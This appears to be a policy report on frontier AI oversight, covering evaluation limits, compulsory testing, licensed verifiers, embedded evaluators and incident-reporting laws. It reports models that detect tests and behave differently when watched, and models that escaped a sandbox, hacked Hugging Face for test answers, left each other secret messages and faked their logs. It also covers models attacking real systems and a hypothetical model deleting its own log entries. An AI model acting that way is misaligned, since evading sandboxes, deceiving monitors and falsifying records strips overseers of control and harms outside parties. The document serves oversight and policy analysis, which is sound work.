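All these limits assume good elicitation, meaning that the testers brought out the best the model could do. The 5% limit applies to L4 with the testers' prompts, tools and budget, and may not hold for someone with better ones. The institute had capped its expert-level flag tasks at 50 million tokens per run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the same cap, at least half of the successful Zero Energy runs would have failed, and the report would have described a considerably weaker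 model. Doing 300 runs instead of 60 would not correct this error if they all stopped too early.

### Models that recognise a test

Statistics also can't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In its first-year account, the institute treated deliberate failure as a future possibility. By 2025 the problem was affecting how testers interpreted real results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown low rates of deception, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo was concerned the model might have behaved well because it had noticed the evaluation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes it as established that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

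Test awareness undermines reassuring results, because a model might hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, or act honestly only while it thinks someone is watching. It matters less when a test shows that a model has a dangerous skill. A model can't fake a break-in, so Zero Energy would show the same ability even if both Astra models had known all along that the network was a simulation.

Suppose a model behaves honestly in all 200 scenarios of a deception test, but in 40 of them it writes in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial. The testers should set those 40 aside. They can't fully trust the other 160 either, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

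Testers have several partial remedies. They can make the test more realistic, for instance by using prompts from recorded conversations with real users, and they can keep checking the model's behavior after release. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that L4 withholds under ordinary prompting. With white-box access, testers can look for internal activity associated with recognizing a test, suppress it and see whether the behavior changes. They can also ask for Larkfield's own test transcripts, which may help them tell whether the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Each of these remedies needs more access than testers usually get. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic about particular cases, since a tester who catches a model changing its behavior has learned something important. But no available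 method lets a tester certify that a model did not change its behavior for the test.

### Two ways to make testing compulsory

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for evaluating their models, which must include documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Companies that sign the code of practice should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. They can meet that standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods, but the code does not define these terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the three terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They would reserve black-box testing for minor updates or low-risk models and use grey-box access when capabilities jump significantly.

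OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the US government's institute, before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

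The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a provision-by-provision critique with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan argues that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". Publicity and later lawsuits may discipline a company in ordinary cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She also notes that the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor stand between a company and its customers, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

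Suppose the law sets a deadline of 30 days and a proper test of L4 takes 28. CAISI is busy with two other models and can't start until day 20, so it would finish on day 48. Under OpenAI's plan, Larkfield may release L4 on day 30, after ten days of testing. With a single extension of 21 days, CAISI would finish with three days to spare, and Larkfield would have lost 18 days. That delay could be expensive if the two other companies were launching competing models, but it could not exceed 21 days.

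The extension seems clearly better for the most capable models. It also matters when the clock starts. OpenAI's list of reasons for a missed deadline ends with "other constraints", which could include a developer being slow to hand over the helpful-only version. A law could keep such delays from using up CAISI's time by starting the clock only when CAISI has all the access it needs.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more favorable to the blueprint in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, writing that it exceeded expectations by a lot but that the details of implementation would matter. A government test with published findings would be more independent than the evaluations the EU requires, which developers may do in-house. But the EU duty applies even when a government office is understaffed, and the Commission can restrict a model if the developer's evidence is poor. The two approaches would work well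 together, since Larkfield would have to test L4 whether or not CAISI had time, and CAISI would check the riskiest results.

### Whether the science can carry legal force

Critics of compulsory testing have a strong case that the methods are not ready. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. She finds no settled method even for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. A law might therefore make companies spend months on tests that measure the wrong thing, and give the public unwarranted confidence in models that pass. Few governments could develop much better methods on their own. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

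Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that even a good test before release can miss what happens later. Someone can fine-tune away a model's safeguards, for as little as $200 in one case it cites, or give the model new tools that make it more dangerous. Thieves can also steal a model the developer decided not to release. The think tank concludes that governments should restrict some systems before anyone builds them. The paper's examples are old by now, but the gaps remain. They are more a reason to retest models after major changes and protect the weights than to skip the test before release.

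Supporters of a legal duty reply that the science will stay immature as long as companies decide what testers may see. The argument has some merit, because AISI asked for enough time and deeper access in its first-year account, and in 2025 it still had less than a week with a leading model. A law can require more time and access, though it can't supply a method for detecting a model that hides its abilities. Voluntary testing has also produced progress. In April 2026 the institute reported the first success on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, and by November it had built a much harder range without any legal power over the developers.

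An obligation would probably speed up research held back by a lack of access, time and comparable data, but do less for the conceptual problems. That is enough to justify requiring tests, access and publication now, but not treating every result alike. A demonstrated ability, such as 12 break-ins in 12 attempts, is strong enough evidence for a law to require better safeguards. A run of failed attempts is much weaker evidence, and a law that treated it as proof of safety would reward developers for giving testers little time and poor tools.

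Legislators should also avoid writing particular tests into law. If Congress had made The Last Ones the official test at the start of 2026, when no model could complete it, the standard would have been out of date by spring. A statute can set the level of access, the number of days and what the developer must publish, and let the institute replace the tests as models improve. Khan warns that whoever writes the benchmarks will largely decide what counts as dangerous. Because OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the companies, she wants the methods to be published and validated by independent experts, and the public body to make the final decision on them.

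## Private auditors and licensed verifiers

Private organizations can check developers as an alternative to government testing, while the government decides who may do the work and acts on what they find. Illinois already makes large developers hire an outside auditor. The FRONTIER Act would go further and license private verifiers to judge whether the biggest companies keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

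### Compliance, adequacy and embedded evaluation

People use the word "auditor" for three jobs. Suppose Larkfield's safety framework promises to test each new model on questions about making toxins, and to add a stronger filter if the model gets more than 40% of them right. Its new model, L4, gets 35% right, so Larkfield releases it with the ordinary filter.

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether Larkfield kept its promise. Larkfield did, so it passes, even if 40% was a foolish limit. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges the limit itself. The assessor might conclude that a model scoring 35% already gives a would-be poisoner too much help, and tell Larkfield to lower the limit. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, compares the two jobs to marking an essay, where the marker can see at a glance whether the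 student has answered the question but has to work to judge the argument.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the same access as an employee. They can check compliance, adequacy or both. They might discover in February that copies of L4 writing code for Larkfield can switch off the software that monitors them, which a yearly review of documents would probably miss.

| Job | Question | Where | Timing |
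|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its framework or the law requires? | Illinois SB 315; FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Yearly |
| Adequacy assessment | Is the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable? | FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months |
| Embedded evaluation | What is happening inside the company now? | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI; California's AB 1 (bill) | Six days to three weeks in the pilots |

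Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. The audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company whose framework is complete but weak could pass.

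The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers, and it specifies in more detail how the audit should work. The auditor would report any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. It would see unredacted documents, though the company could forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on company premises. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own auditing duties, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets.

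### How a licensed verifier would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the adequacy assessments. The steps below follow the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, and later versions may differ. Suppose Larkfield has grown large enough for the top tier and wants to hire a verifier called Ashgrove.

Ashgrove would first need a license from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers fix problems, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that Ashgrove is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

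Larkfield would then choose Ashgrove from among the licensed verifiers. The bill provides no public money for assessments, so Larkfield would presumably pay. The bill bans tying an auditor's fee to the result, but only in its provisions on compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write.

Ashgrove could demand unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models that Larkfield uses only in-house. Larkfield could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Ashgrove would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it saw.

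Ashgrove would send its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for Larkfield to soften the findings before officials read them. If Ashgrove reports on March 1 that L4's toxin filter is weak, Larkfield must reply in writing by March 15. Ashgrove must then give a signed opinion by March 22 on whether Larkfield's plans are good enough. By March 31, Larkfield must send officials its own report with that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of Ashgrove's findings.

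Larkfield could still refuse to strengthen the filter. The bill sets fines for denying access or failing to report, but it doesn't list ignoring a verifier's advice as a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it isn't clear whether the developer or the verifier would have to act. Officials would at least know that Ashgrove thought the response inadequate.

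If Ashgrove determines that L4 poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, so a verifier reluctant to upset its client could delay the referral by studying the evidence for another week.

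### What counts as acceptable

To meet the bill's standard for adequacy, a developer must reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each.

Suppose Ashgrove expects L4 to bring $20 billion in benefits and puts the chance that it contributes to a trillion-dollar disaster at 1%. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so on the simplest reading L4 passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and L4 fails. No available test can distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, so a verifier under pressure could easily choose the more convenient number. Many people would also object to a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected loss, particularly those who would share the losses and get little of the benefit.

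Under the June 2026 discussion draft, CAISI would instead have set the acceptable level of risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop the IVO idea, describes this arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). CAISI would also have licensed the verifiers. That seems better than leaving the judgment about risk to each verifier, although the July bill does let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments.

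Hadfield also argues that funding CAISI to run the tests itself wouldn't be enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet. The strongest independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Investors and skilled researchers would have a reason to develop the science that better tests require if the law guaranteed verifiers access and customers.

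That is plausible, but if nobody knows how to measure some catastrophic risks, the Under Secretary can't easily find that every element of a verifier's plan is adequate. A strict official might license nobody. The duty to hire a verifier would then never begin, because it starts, at the earliest, one year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its license. A more relaxed official would approve methods that can't support the verdicts.

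### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as checking a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards, using information that the public can't see. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make verdicts more useful by showing readers how far the auditor relied on the company's word.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, involves more private information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At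 AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An AAL-1 auditor at Larkfield might test the copy of L4 that the company supplied and report that its filter works. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and look at how Larkfield divides its computing power among projects, which could reveal a stronger, undisclosed model. The auditor would have to work at AAL-4 to be confident that Larkfield wasn't hiding one.

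The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access that might support AAL-2, but it has no equivalent scale. An IVO would have to describe its methods and any limits on its work. That helps experts, but a minister or an insurer could compare two reports more easily if each stated a level. However, companies might advertise the level as a safety grade. A thorough audit of a dangerous company could earn AAL-2, because the level measures confidence in the findings, not whether they are favorable.

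Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. If Ashgrove approves L4 in March and Larkfield lets L4 launch training runs in April, Ashgrove's approval shouldn't stand until September. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring an IVO to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

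### Evaluators inside the company

Continuous access would help a verifier notice that sort of change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

The second was an investigation at OpenAI, whose models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days there in July and August. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The visit shows that outsiders can investigate a real incident on site, but that a handful of people can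 cover little in six days.

Charnock and colleagues use these pilots to work out what a permanent arrangement should look like. They consider what evaluators should examine, how they should gather information, when they should visit, for how long and on what terms, what they should publish, and whom they should alert if something is wrong.

At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine how the company monitors its agents, what the agents are permitted to do, and whether the models behave as their developers intended. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators should remain in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details from the report but not findings that merely embarrass it. Serious concerns that the company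 leaves unresolved would go to its board or a similar body and, if that failed, to the government.

Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator working on site will see secrets unrelated to the assessment, and may turn up evidence that someone later uses in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. They point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on site. But those inspectors have legal powers, whereas a private evaluator without legal backing can stay only as long as the company wants.

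Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised outside evaluators employee-like access. A California bill, the ASSURE Act, would make such arrangements mandatory. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

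Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, AB 1, on December 7, 2026. It would amend SB 53, lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The lower threshold would already cover Larkfield's L4 as it stood after its first stage of training, at 3.6×10^25 operations. However, the federal FRONTIER Act's clause on state auditing duties would probably block the bill's requirement for embedded evaluators. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) also points to a possible conflict with the June discussion draft, which would override state laws on model development for three years.

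### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a looser promise to the federal government in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. The White House published deadlines on December 3, after the companies met its AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies would set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

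The accord is voluntary. Its published deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing the audit, and it doesn't specify what the auditor may see, what standard to apply or who gets the report. The order of the dates is also odd, since companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the new controls. Larkfield could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reads its public documents and reports privately to management in 2028. The accord could still be useful if companies hire serious auditors and publish the terms.

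### Whether a paid verifier will be strict

The usual objection to private verification is that a company will hire whichever verifier is easiest to please, a problem other industries have often faced.

Companies have long chosen and paid the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt the next year and Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, made lead audit partners rotate every five years and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, and experience since then suggests that this can work tolerably well with close supervision. But financial auditors also have detailed standards to apply, which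 AI verifiers lack.

Credit-rating agencies are a more worrying comparison because a few large clients brought them so much repeat business. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their next deal to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Poor models and falling house prices explain some of these downgrades, so the fact that banks paid for the ratings can't explain all of them.

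In aircraft certification, the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. That system failed to correct dangerous flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An IVO would be more independent than a Boeing employee. But the FAA also understood too little about the software, and the Under Secretary could have the same problem if only the verifiers had the expertise. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI for its measurement skills, even though it would have no formal role in the July bill.

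Supporters of IVOs expect competition to keep standards up. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, stresses that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work is inadequate. King adds that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges too much. That is true, but a developer may be happy with one that is quick, cheap and lenient, so standards have to depend mainly on the threat of losing the license.

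Suppose Ashgrove expects $20 million in future profit from Larkfield, and an honest but harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client. The honest report then has an expected cost of $6 million. A lenient report could cost Ashgrove its license, worth $60 million, if it were exposed. If only a disaster would expose it, and the chance of that is 1%, the expected cost is $0.6 million, a tenth as much. If the Under Secretary then orders other verifiers to repeat some assessments, and the chance of exposure rises to 15%, the expected cost of the lenient report rises to $9 million and the honest report becomes the better choice.

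The bill allows such repeat assessments but doesn't require them. It also sensibly revokes a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives Ashgrove a good reason to put its warnings in writing.

### Assignment, pooled fees, rotation and liability

A more direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing their verifiers. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an official would assign each one a verifier, preferably at random from those with the right skills. Good evidence for this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there ordinarily chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions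 just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers had some factories use randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also far easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk. Still, the result is a strong reason to be wary of letting developers choose their own auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

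Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Shared funding can free such a body from dependence on a single client, but the largest developers might still influence it together if they controlled its budget or board. A compulsory government levy would be safer than contributions that companies can withdraw.

Rotating verifiers would limit the friendships and habits that build up when the same people check the same company for years, a particular danger for embedded evaluators. But new verifiers take time to learn a company's systems. If that takes four months, changing verifiers every two years would leave Larkfield with an inexperienced one for a sixth of the time, compared with a fifteenth if it changed every five years. Rotating individual staff at different times would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm. Brundage and colleagues want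 cooling-off periods for people who move between laboratories and verifiers in either direction, but many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked at a frontier company, so long periods would leave verifiers short of staff.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs too much protection from liability. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could recover nothing from a verifier that was only careless. Some protection makes sense, because a small firm can't insure against a trillion-dollar disaster and might otherwise stay out of the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they follow established best practices. Congress could also cap damages for negligence at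 a few times the verifier's annual fee, which an insurer could cover and which would still give firms a reason to be careful.

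## Reporting incidents to the government

Auditors and evaluators examine a company only at certain times. Between those checks, officials depend on the company to tell them when something goes wrong, and incident-reporting laws are meant to ensure that it does. These laws were first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. California was the only US state whose reporting law had taken effect, and its officials decided that the hack did not qualify as a reportable incident.

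### The breakouts of 2026

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure how well its models could hack. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials, in search of the answers to their test. The attack took more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours.

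Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test and disclosed its part on July 21. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement (Fortune, 2026).

METR and Redwood Research published the results of their investigation late that month. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.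 The best public account therefore omits what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it, which is the information a regulator would most want.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own Claude models. The models had attacked real outside systems during cyber tests that someone had misconfigured and left connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

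A smaller case shows how long detection can take. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip ended up as spam and did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Reporting deadlines generally start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this with a request that companies look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports. California also lets members of the public file reports.

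### What the laws count

Once a company has noticed something, it has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. California, New York and Illinois all use the same one. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
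- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. On August 10 Larkfield discovered that an outsider had copied L4's weights. If nobody has been hurt, Larkfield doesn't have to report the theft in any of the three states, which is odd because the thief now has the whole model. The EU's code expressly lists theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that has signed the code should report the theft within five days, by August 15.

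The table compares the four regimes. The California column follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. The EU column combines the AI Act with the code of practice.

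| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four categories above | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
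| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share with other agencies | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
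| Near misses | No, though the deception category needs no injury | Same | Same | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Internal use | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | Same | Same | Disputed for models not yet on the market |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum also gives Illinois's deadline as 72 hours. The deadline is easy to get wrong because so much of Illinois's law copies California's.

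### Two incidents under four laws

The hack of Hugging Face injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so only the deception category could apply. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined each element of that category and found it doubtful that the element was met. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew at the time whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that METR found have since made the case for deception much stronger.

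The hack also took place during an evaluation. KQED reads the law as excluding it for that reason, but Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the wording better. The exception covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task and did not plan for the models to deceive the company or attack a real business.

The hardest element to judge is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think a hack with limited losses falls far short of the mass harm the law is meant to address. But the definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. A court could reasonably rule either way.

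On August 10, before METR published its findings, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". If California's law required a report, and OpenAI discovered the incident no later than July 21, the report was due by August 5. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 only on July 6, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Either law would have raised the same doubt about the definition, but any report would have been due by July 24.

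The EU's code provides a clearer basis for requiring a report, because it lists cyberattacks and does not require that the model deceived anyone. Under the code, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office by July 26. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is a good argument that the unreleased model was exempt. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The hack also may not have been a "serious incident" under the Act itself, whose list of harms does not mention cyber breaches.

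The three states' deception category doesn't apply to Mythos 5's malicious package if Anthropic is right that the model concealed nothing.

| | OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Mythos 5's malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| California | Doubtful, and officials said no; if due, by August 5 to the Office of Emergency Services | No, unless someone was injured |
| New York | Not in effect; otherwise doubtful, by July 24 to the Financial Services office | Not in effect; otherwise no |
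| Illinois | Not in effect; otherwise doubtful, by July 24 to the emergency agency and Attorney General | Not in effect; otherwise no |
| EU | Arguably, by July 26 to the AI Office | Possibly, within five days of Anthropic realizing what had happened, if the breach was serious |

The duty to report should not depend on whether a model hid what it did, because a government would also want to know about a model that openly attacks strangers' computers. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company may need a long investigation to establish deception or increased risk, even though the purpose of a report is to start such an investigation.

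### The clock and the reports

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield notices on August 10 that L4 has been deleting entries from its own activity log. The company's lawyers take until August 24 to conclude that this is a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident. Larkfield could argue that it discovered the incident on August 24 and has until September 8, but the state would probably count from August 10, making the deadline August 25. In New York the reporting period also starts when the company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the deleted entries were enough, the report was due on August 13. New York's wording is better because a company can't gain time by delaying its legal conclusion.

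Larkfield's report could be a single paragraph. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, at least on the reporting form, whether it involved internal use. Larkfield may send an amended report if it learns more, but none of the three laws requires it to. New York's office can write rules to request further information after an incident, which the other two laws don't clearly allow.

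The EU's code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the cause and the company's response. It also calls for an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Larkfield reported the theft of L4's weights on August 15, an update would be due by September 12. If it resolved the incident on September 30, the final report would be due by November 29.

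Arnold and Llerena also favor a brief notice followed by a full report. For the Hugging Face hack, they would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Somebody has to write up these details eventually, but engineers still trying to contain a model shouldn't have to spend the first three days on it. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company with embedded evaluators could get an independent account sooner, because it would already have settled the terms of access.

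### What the agency does with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't give the office a specific power to question a developer or inspect its records. An official who reads that L4 deleted log entries can ask Larkfield for the rest of the log, but Larkfield might not provide it.

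*Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), treats triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also concludes that the state needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help because emergency managers usually know little about AI models.

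A good triage system would separate events that need action the same day from those that are useful mainly as data. Stolen weights or an escaped model still running on the internet would need immediate action, while a failed attempt to leave a sandbox can usually wait. The workload would be manageable. If five developers each reported 40 minor events a month, and an analyst spent two hours on each, reviewing them would take 4,800 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs.

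Officials in California, Illinois and New York may pass incident reports to the federal government. New York also lists the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use among the documents officials may pass on, but California and Illinois do not. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models is especially likely to matter for national security. None of the three laws requires a developer to warn the victim of an incident. Hugging Face found the intruder itself, but a smaller company might not have.

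The public will learn relatively little about reported incidents. California must publish anonymized, aggregated information about them every year from January 1, 2027. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. There are so few frontier developers that a report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes.

California's system has few visible results so far. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, but its page on the system, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports received. If there have been none, companies could be breaking the law, or the definition could be so narrow that they have had nothing to report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned of this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). At the August hearing, Assemblymember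 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Why companies stay silent

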